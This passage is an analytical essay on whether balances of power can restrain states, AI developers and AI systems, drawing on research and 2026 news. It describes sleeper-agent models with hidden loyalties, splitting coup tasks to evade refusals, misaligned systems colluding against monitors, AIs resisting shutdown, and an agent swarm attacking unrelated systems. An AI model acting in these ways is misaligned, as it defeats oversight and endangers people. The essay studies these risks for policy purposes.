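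Aarne and Petrie warn that even states with equally capable AI could become unequal in power. A state with more chips can run more copies of the same model. The United States had about five times China's share of the world's AI computing clusters, according to Segal's figures for May 2025, so an identical model would have given it roughly five times as many artificial workers if the chips were equally efficient. A state with better factories could also turn the same designs into more drones. Limits on drones and other forces might help, although a large fleet of delivery drones could be hard to distinguish from a reserve air force.

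States that expect to lead will prefer a narrower promise, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader keeps its advantage but promises not to undermine others' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy weapons that threaten them. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent in 1972 by agreeing to limit missile defences, which could have weakened each side's ability to retaliate. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. A lagging state that accepts a sovereignty guarantee may be far behind by the time someone invents a weapon the negotiators did not foresee. Aarne and Petrie therefore think laggards may push for a balance while they still have leverage.

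Engineered parity thus relies on countervailing force from the start. The leader has to agree to the chips, and it has little reason to agree unless its rivals can already threaten it or offer something it wants. If they can, the chips could preserve their leverage after their other means of pressure have weakened.

### Can a leader bind itself?

Patell and Guest offer the most serious challenge to the restraint claim. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning destroy their independence, even if AI made this easy. They address the government rather than the companies that build the AI, partly because rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American power.

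One approach is to send a *costly signal*, an action whose cost gives others a reason to believe a promise. Patell and Guest use a model in which the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell which must decide whether to attack before the United States becomes dominant. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 from trampling the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to reassure the rival and avoid war. An aggressive one would spend up to 130, because peace would also give it the chance to trample the rival later. Spending money now that it cannot recover therefore doesn't show that a government is restrained, since an aggressive one would be willing to spend even more.

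A penalty for breaking the promise works better, provided it is larger than the gain, which in this example means at least 100. A president who publicly promises restraint may lose some reputation by breaking the promise, but American voters might not mind if the victim was an enemy. Other countries might object strongly but be unable to do anything about it.

A penalty that would hurt a country today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change too. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination is easy. The rival has to judge how a future government would act in a position no government has ever been in.

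Patell and Guest suggest some larger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might capture the chips first, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Patell and Guest also suggest a mechanism that would automatically disable important American systems after a first strike. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

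The other approach is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which makes trampling difficult or impossible. Developers might build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, or that refuses to help attack another country even when its own government orders it to. Engineers might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that shut down when they cross a border. The border rule is easier to enforce because the weapon needs only to detect its location, while a rule against firing first requires it to identify an attack, which either side may try to fake.

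Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably refuse such orders. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems were safe, that no secret ones existed and that the safe systems would not help build unsafe successors. Even an AI that refuses to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to design them.

Many of these measures fit the restraint claim better than they first seem to. A country that can destroy American chips is a countervailing force, even if the United States gave it that power voluntarily. A foreclosure guarantee removes part of the dominance that the claim is about. Patell and Guest acknowledge that it is partly a matter of definition whether a state with such limits is restraining itself or has no decisive advantage at all. Signals about a government's character challenge the claim more directly, but they are the weakest of the proposals.

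They also find, more hopefully, that when AI dominance is uncertain, a modest reassurance from the United States could be enough to keep the peace. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 30 if it fought a preventive war. It should wait if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 30 percent. If American dominance is certain, the United States must convince the rival that the chance of aggression is below 30 percent. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such dominance, and a 60 percent chance that, if it can, the United States would get it first. Even if the rival is 90 percent sure that a dominant United States would trample it, the overall chance is only 27 percent, so it should wait.

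Patell and Guest consider this situation more realistic than one where dominance is certain. The threshold may also be much higher than 30 percent, since a preventive war between nuclear powers could be nearly as bad as being trampled. Reassurance may only have to last until the rival catches up. But as AI improves, the rival may become surer that dominance is possible, so a promise that was once adequate may not be enough a year later.

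Avoiding a preventive war is also different from restraining a dominant state. In the example, the rival waits even though it expects the United States to break its promise if it ever gets the chance. Patell and Guest show how a promise might be credible enough to prevent an attack. They give much less reason to doubt the restraint claim, which implies that the leader would not keep the promise after becoming dominant.

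Congress could make an attack somewhat harder by demanding a say in any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers in combat and end within hours.

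### Could AI overcome nuclear weapons?

Those who think a decisive strategic advantage is possible emphasise the speed of invention more than any single weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and cyberattacks, but they mainly argue that a state with superhuman scientists could keep producing new weapons before its rivals had countered the previous ones. An initial lead might also grow, because better AI helps develop better AI.

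Doubters reply that retaliation would become tolerable only under demanding technical conditions. Coates, one of the researchers Patell and Guest cite, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. If a country can still launch 200 warheads after a first strike, and the attacker's defences stop each one with 99 percent probability, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one gets through. To bring that below 5 percent, the defences would have to let through no more than about one warhead in 4,000.

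This calculation favours those who doubt that an attack would succeed, because it treats each interception as independent. A cyberattack on the victim's command system might disable all 200 warheads together, and AI that could locate every submarine would change the odds just as suddenly. But the attacker would have to trust a plan it could never fully rehearse, against an enemy that could build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner. The United States could not count on an easy victory even during its nuclear monopoly.

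The doubters have the stronger case for the first years of a lead, because building missile defences takes time and rivals can watch it happen. Their case is weaker over decades, since nobody can list the technologies that superintelligence might invent. Nuclear weapons also protect only the states that have them or have a reliable nuclear-armed ally. A leading state that couldn't disarm Russia or China could still be strong enough to dictate terms to many countries without that protection.

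### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The talks on guardrails produced no signed agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned follow-up as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

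ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the next summit, in Washington in September, led both governments to issue statements announcing a channel for AI-related incidents. They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". An incident channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack, but it does not let either side inspect the other's AI projects or limit how far ahead one can get.

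The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is much less definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a spoken account by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow a machine to make many smaller decisions alone. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that is vaguer still. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that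 neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

Neither government has accepted parity. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved. Requiring a human to approve an attack does little to restrain a dominant state, because that human may want to attack.

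*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when states would gain by agreeing to a moratorium on superintelligence. It discusses work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who think the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to stop if the other stops too. They think this describes the AI race because even the winner may start a great war or lose control of its AI.

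Which game the two states are in depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to each state, winning the race is worth 20, losing it is worth -10, and a disaster is worth -20 to each. If a race by either state has a 10 percent chance of disaster, racing while the other pauses is worth 16, so each is tempted to cheat. At 35 percent it is worth only 6, so both prefer the joint pause. But a state that pauses alone still does worst. At that level of risk, if two racing states have equal chances of winning, each should pause only if it is at least 71 percent sure that the other will. Shared fear of disaster can make restraint rational, but restraint is still risky, and a state cannot easily tell how much its rival fears disaster.

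Inspection could raise that confidence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks could matter most for a pause, if they reach the leading projects in both the United States and China and are thorough enough for each government to believe the results.

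## Would competing AI developers check one another?

Private companies run most of the leading AI projects, so a dominant actor in AI could be a firm instead of a state. One hope is that the firms will restrain one another. If several developers stay about equally strong, none of them has a decisive capability that the others lack, and people who deal with one developer can switch to another.

### The case for several developers

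A customer who distrusts one company's model can switch to another's. An engineer who thinks a project is reckless can resign and still work on advanced AI, and a government can refuse a supplier's terms if others sell something about as good. Each of these is a commercial loss for the developer, like the losses that kept the caravans honest with African villages. A monopolist would have much less reason to fear such losses.

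Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take much more interest in the practice, though he is not a neutral source. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the mechanism and calls most of the effects good, but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

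Customers' freedom to switch companies also helps those with bad intentions. If one company refuses to help a government spy on its critics, the government can look for another that will. Competition gives companies a reason to please their customers, which protects other people only when the customers care about those people.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader case for dispersing power in his essay "Balance of Power" (December 2025). With economies of scale, a firm with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress. Suppose its lead grows from 2 to 1 to 2.02 to 1 in one round. If each later round raises the ratio to the same power, the lead reaches about 4 to 1 after 50 rounds and 18 to 1 after 100.

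Buterin thinks two things used to limit such gaps. Large organisations wasted effort on internal politics and struggled to manage distant branches, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and rivals copied products. Automation now lets a few people run a huge operation. Companies can also let millions of people use a product over the internet without letting anyone inspect or modify it, so they keep control of it as its use spreads. Faster progress widens the gaps further by fitting more rounds of growth into each year.

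His remedy is to force technology to spread. He points to existing rules that do this, such as the European Union's requirement that phones share a standard charger, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that oblige anyone who builds on shared code to share the result. He suggests going further by taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are. He also favours *adversarial interoperability*, which means building products that work with a company's platform without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

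The most thorough way to spread AI is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computers can run and alter the model. This protects users if the company changes its terms, but it also means the company cannot take the model back from criminals. Buterin acknowledges that spreading power puts dangerous abilities in more hands, and he wants much more investment in defensive technology to compensate, so his proposal depends on defence keeping up with attack.

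### Less time for safety

Some of the people who most want to slow the race also fear concentrated power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He notes that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models, and in some cases could influence hundreds of millions of users. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also argues that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on alignment.

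*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a model to show how a close race could discourage precautions. Suppose that taking every precaution would set a developer back a year, and that a developer who takes a fraction *s* of them avoids disaster with probability *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much each side would hate to see the other win.

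The leader is Δ years ahead, and both sides know it. If the leader takes a fraction *s* of the precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind only if

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With a three-month lead and an *e* of 1, the leader can take only a quarter of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If *e* is 0.5, it can take half of the precautions with the same lead and all of them with a six-month lead. At exact parity it takes none for any *e* above zero.

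The model overstates the effect, because it has a single prize for one winner and no customers or regulators to punish careless firms along the way. Real developers lose business when their AI systems misbehave. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it suggests that making rivals less afraid of each other's success could do as much good as a longer lead. The same paper also finds that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, which is a difficulty for proposals that governments publish such information.

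Parity would also be hard to create. A government would have to measure abilities that companies partly conceal, then hold back the leader or help the laggards, and repeat this every few months. Forcing the leader to share its models would weaken its reason to invest in them and give more people the chance to misuse or steal them.

### How large are the gaps?

By late 2026 the leading American developers were close. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying they are "rarely more than a few months apart", though this is one competitor's estimate, not an independent measurement.

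If a developer that keeps its weights private became abusive, its customers could also switch to a model with published weights, which nobody can withdraw, though it might be less capable.

Public test scores are a poor measure of an AI developer's power. They compare single models and don't reflect how many copies each company can run. They also omit models that companies keep to themselves, which may matter most in a bid for power.

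Small differences in a score can conceal large differences in usefulness, too. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time and another 97 percent. On a job of 50 steps in which any mistake is fatal, the first succeeds about 8 percent of the time and the second about 22 percent. (A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do much better.)

AI that does AI research could turn a short lead into a large one. If a company is three months ahead when its AI starts speeding up its research tenfold, it makes thirty months' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival reaches the same point, though the two are still three months apart on the calendar. Amodei believes progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors. He writes that this is starting to happen across the industry,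 including at Anthropic. The rival might still catch up by copying or hiring, or because both run short of chips. But if the speed-up is large, parity could disappear before a regulator could write a rule to restore it.

### Seizing power without many people

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse, as reluctant soldiers did in Seoul in 2024. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. It predicts that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system.

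The most direct route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow illegal orders, whereas a human army might have split or stayed in its barracks.

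An AI's loyalties can also be secret. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, including systems that an army later buys. Researchers have already built models, called sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Testers might miss such a loyalty, particularly if the company's technology is far ahead of theirs.

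The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest AI. A few executives or officials with that access might have the AI design weapons or take over military robots that the state already owns. They may not need to control most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

Competition among developers helps mainly by preventing exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Rival companies do little to stop a president from demanding obedient AI systems, and may even compete to supply them. Solving alignment would not remove the danger either, since developers could successfully align an AI system with one person's wishes.

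Forethought wants developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, have several independent groups test whether the models obey, and search models and training data for secret loyalties. It wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering. It also wants developers to share information about their models' abilities and give several independent bodies access to the models. It recommends that governments require all this, keep their own AI out of partisan work, and ensure that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that they avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

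Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, but this is safer than relying on one only if the other systems can and will stop any that are secretly loyal to someone plotting a coup. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of having sold systems with such a loyalty. If a coup needs the systems of at least two suppliers, the chance that a coup is possible falls from 10 percent with a single supplier to 2.8 percent. If any one supplier's systems are enough, the chance rises to 27 percent.

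A leader determined to seize power could first remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that this would be harder once several institutions share control of them, and that some leaders consider a coup only when an easy opportunity appears. It adds that powerful people who don't yet know who will be able to seize power have reason to agree on safeguards now. This argument resembles Weingast's account of constitutions and has the same weakness, because anyone who already expects to be able to seize power gains less by agreeing.

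### Rules for the models

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could try to make it refuse the orders that people used to refuse. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution for Claude, a statement of how its models should behave and why, published in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to withhold its help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

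Claude should judge whether power is legitimate partly by how people gain it, for example through an election or through fraud or coercion. It should also consider whether courts, voters and the press can still hold those people to account, and whether they act openly. Ordinary politics and business involve seeking advantage, so Claude must often use its own judgement. But helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things it must never do, whatever the argument or instruction.

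Such rules could make a difference, because one model may do the work of millions of people and all its copies may refuse at once. But failure would also be more dangerous, because an argument that deceives one copy will probably deceive them all. In a human army, people have different consciences, so a plotter who persuades one colonel still has to persuade the next.

Training may not make an AI follow the rules reliably, and an attempted coup would be very different from most training examples. A plotter could also divide the work so that no single request looked suspicious. One copy of the AI might draw up a staff rota, another test a communications network and a third summarise emergency law.

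The developer also writes the rules and can change them. Anthropic applies the constitution to its general-access models, but it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. A chief executive planning a coup would presumably use a model trained without the rule, so Forethought wants security measures that bind executives and wants outsiders to be able to examine the training. Without such checks, the constitution restrains customers more than Anthropic itself.

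A model that refuses illegal orders may also refuse lawful ones, and an elected government would have good reason to object if a company's software decided which of the government's policies were legitimate.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow down without halting training. He cited the faster pace of progress and a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to inspect its training methods and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

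Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a leading AI developer, wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes none of them giving a speed or date, and notes that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

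The developers had reasons to wait. Rivals that agree to release products more slowly may break competition law. That law protects customers' ability to go elsewhere, so a joint slowdown would suspend some of the restraint that competition is supposed to provide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles.

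Amodei limits the slowdown to the lead that American companies have over Chinese ones, since he thinks a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He wants to use that lead, which is Δ in the racing model, for safety. If China were level with the United States, American companies slowing down alone would have no lead to use.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Supreme Court similarly said that Congress had a "moral obligation" under the Kiowa treaty, but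 allowed Congress to break it.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in November. This is the most substantial result so far because outsiders can now catch some broken promises, though they can still punish a company only by telling others.

Progress on limiting the speed of development has been slower. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial, and it would use up about half of a three-month lead. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could grow longer.

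Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total 84 days. That is much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September, though Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a first step.

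The six-week delay is some evidence against the strong restraint claim, since no rival or regulator compelled it. But members of Congress were calling for action on AI at the time, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Anthropic also markets itself to recruits and customers as the careful company. It is hard to say how much of the delay Anthropic would have accepted without these pressures.

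The accord's first deadlines came out of a 3 December meeting between the signatories and the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by that later date. The reported milestones don't limit the pace of development or set a penalty for missing a deadline.

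Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, while leaving companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. A law covering all American developers would let each slow down without falling behind the others. It would also subject Anthropic to a penalty it does not control if it broke its promises.

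## Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

Audits and speed limits for developers are based on the assumption that people will still direct the strongest AI systems. If those systems start pursuing their own goals, people could be by far the weakest party. Some writers hope that people would still be safe as long as no AI system dominates the others.

### A coalition with room for people

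The hope that a balance among AI systems would protect people rests on the balancing claim. If several AI systems have similar power and one tries to take over, the others stand to lose, so they have reason to combine against it. People could join the coalition and ask for protection in return. Similarly, in multiplayer strategy games, the other players tend to ally against whoever pulls ahead.

Suppose one system has 45 units of power and is trying to dominate two others, which have 24 and 20. People have 2. The two threatened systems fall short with 44, but with people's help they have 46, so they should be willing to offer people a good deal. If the system with 24 grows to 26, the two can resist without help, and people lose their bargaining power even though they still have 2 units. People's help is decisive only when the two sides are very evenly matched.

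The coalition also has to be strong enough to win, which depends on how fast AI improves. If the leader is three months ahead and capability doubles every six months, it is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival, and two or three rivals could stop it. If capability doubles every week, three months is 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Defence must also be reasonably easy, because a leader that can disable its rivals one by one never has to face them together. Even a coalition that is strong enough can fall apart, as those against Qin did.

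In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are probably safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity, so a single dominant system would give people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on people's side, and even misaligned systems might want people as allies.

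This argument requires a critical mass of aligned systems, and people's chances depend heavily on how large that is. Suppose there are 20 systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one aligned system is enough to protect people, they have an 88 percent chance of being protected. If it takes five, they have about a 4 percent chance, which is worse than relying on a single system. These figures assume that each system's alignment is independent of the others', but developers use similar training methods, so one flaw in those methods could misalign all 20.

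Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that for a balance to protect people, long wars between AI systems would have to be rare, since people could die in them as bystanders. They call their preference for many systems tentative.

### Deals that leave people out

The models in *The Polarity Problem* assume that AI systems fight instead of bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that rivals would hide their abilities and the leader would face a commitment problem. They accept that bargaining might sometimes work, and think this would help several systems survive. But peace among AI systems could be bad for people.

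One reader of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), an online essay about legal rights for AI, pointed out in a reply that AI systems that don't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Suppose four equally strong systems own 90 percent of the world's resources and people own the other 10. If the systems divide people's share equally, each goes from 22.5 percent to 25, and the balance among them doesn't change. Russia, Prussia and Austria did much the same when they partitioned Poland. Whatever helps AI systems ally against a would-be dominator, such as being able to inspect one another's code, would also help them make this deal.

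A system may refuse the deal because it worries about being robbed next. If joining would leave it with 25 percent of the world's resources instead of 22.5, it should refuse once it thinks the deal creates more than a 10 percent chance that the others will later take everything it has. If people own only 1 percent of the world's resources, each system would gain so little that a 1 percent risk is enough to deter it. Mutual fear among AI systems could therefore protect people, but only if robbing people makes the systems more likely to rob one another.

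There may also be fewer independent systems than there seem to be. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Copies don't always look after one another; in SovSim, models playing the king often ruined peasants played by the same model. But copies share the same weaknesses, so it would be unwise to count each one as a separate check on the others.

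### How much leverage would people need?

Mohseni examines whether people and AI can both benefit from living together when AI is far more capable. In the paper's model, the two sides bargain over how to divide all resources. Mohseni compares the result with a *baseline*, which is how well off people were before AI, when they had all the resources but used them less productively.

Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which may be much lower than this baseline because they could lose land or energy to the AI if talks failed. People can do better if they have leverage, which has two sources in the model. One is the AI's need for people. Mohseni measures the AI's *independence*, *θ*, as the fraction of its output that it could produce without them. The other is the loss people can impose, *γ*, which is the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose if bargaining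 failed.

If the AI does not care about people at all, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

*h* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

Here *h* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them, so *h* is 10 percent.

| AI's independence (*θ*) | Cost people can impose (*γ*) | Limit on what the AI will give up | Enough for people? |
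|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 95% | 0 | 5% | No |
| 95% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 100% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | Yes |

Once the AI needs nothing from people, they can secure their tenth by bargaining only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Otherwise the AI does better by refusing and accepting the damage.

A "yes" in the table means a good deal is possible, not that people will get it. Suppose the AI depends on people completely but has nearly all the bargaining power. Keeping human workers and their infrastructure going takes 5 percent of resources, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half of their former welfare. The AI then gives people only 5 percent of resources. This leaves them about 62 percent as well off as they were before AI, according to the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare.

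Two AI systems that both want human workers will bid against each other, but neither will pay more than the workers add to its output. If people add 5 percent, the bidding stops at 5 percent, however many systems take part. This is a serious problem for the hope that a balance among AI systems would protect people, because competition doesn't make the systems need human help.

People's power to do damage may not last either. If they can destroy 15 units of output when the AI could produce 100, they have enough leverage to secure their 10 percent. When the AI can produce 1,000, the same damage is only 1.5 percent of output. People would then have to be able to do more damage or get by on a smaller share. If productivity rose a hundredfold, for example, they would need only 1 percent of resources. But people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only so far.

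Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend less on people and that people will be able to do it less damage in proportion to its output. Both assumptions are plausible, but the model doesn't prove that people will lose their leverage. New kinds of work for people could keep the AI dependent on them for longer.

### When the AI has to care

Without leverage, people stay above their baseline only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Let *α* be this weight, from 0 for an AI that cares only about its own goal to 1 for a perfectly aligned one. Let *κ* be how much the AI could achieve towards its goal with all the resources, and *b* be people's welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in Mohseni's formula. Leaving people the share *h* costs the AI *κh*, so it has to satisfy

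*α* ≥ *κh* / (*κh* + *b*)

With *h* at a tenth, the AI must give people's welfare a weight of at least 0.61 when *κ* is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.994 when it is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, so only the trend is meaningful. As capability grows, the required alignment approaches perfection, because sparing the same share of resources requires the AI to give up more of what it wants.

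This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI grows more capable, the value it places on extra resources must rise without limit relative to their value to people. For example, an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another power station, but one that wants to run a particular hospital well would eventually have no use for another.

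Near-perfect alignment is unnecessary if the AI's goal is satiable. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of assumptions. In cases where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median required weight was 0.984 if the value of its goal grew with its capability and 0.511 if that value did not grow. These medians depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but the difference is large enough to make satiable goals worth designing for. The required weight also stops rising if AI makes resources more productive for people as fast as its own capability grows.

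When many AI systems compete, caring about people may be a disadvantage. Suppose aligned systems leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more grow faster. Monitors catch a misaligned system 30 percent of the time and take away half its resources. The expected penalty is then 15 percent, which is more than the 10 percent the system keeps by leaving people nothing, so misaligned systems die out. If monitors catch only 15 percent, the expected penalty falls to 7.5 percent, which is less than the 10 percent kept, and misaligned systems take over.

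AI systems might monitor one another, as the branches of a government do. But if misaligned systems let each other off, detection gets worse as they become more common. With Mohseni's first set of numbers, the aligned systems win only if misaligned ones start out as less than a third of the population. Above that, the checks fail completely. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch.

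### Trade with something much stronger

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. They start from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A developer will want to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, and a system that can foresee this has reason to resist. Each side then does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful.

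They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Nobody could enforce a contract in which people and AI promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each bargain would make both sides a little richer, and together the bargains would give each side a reason to keep the other alive, much as credit did for the villages that traded with armed caravans.

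Salib and Goldstein argue that such trade could continue even if AI were better than people at everything. An AI system might be able to maintain a data centre in one hour, but earn $10,000 if it spent that hour on research. It would then do better to pay a person $500 for the maintenance, even if the person took ten hours. This holds only while the system's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $100 an hour, the person can charge no more than $100 for the whole job. If computing becomes cheaper still, the person may not be able to live on the pay.

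Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their proposal because these "may simply not need anything from humans" and might run no risk by attacking them. They think only an extraordinarily powerful system would reach that point. It would need to have no use for human work and be able to win a war almost without losses, before people could destroy their own resources out of spite.

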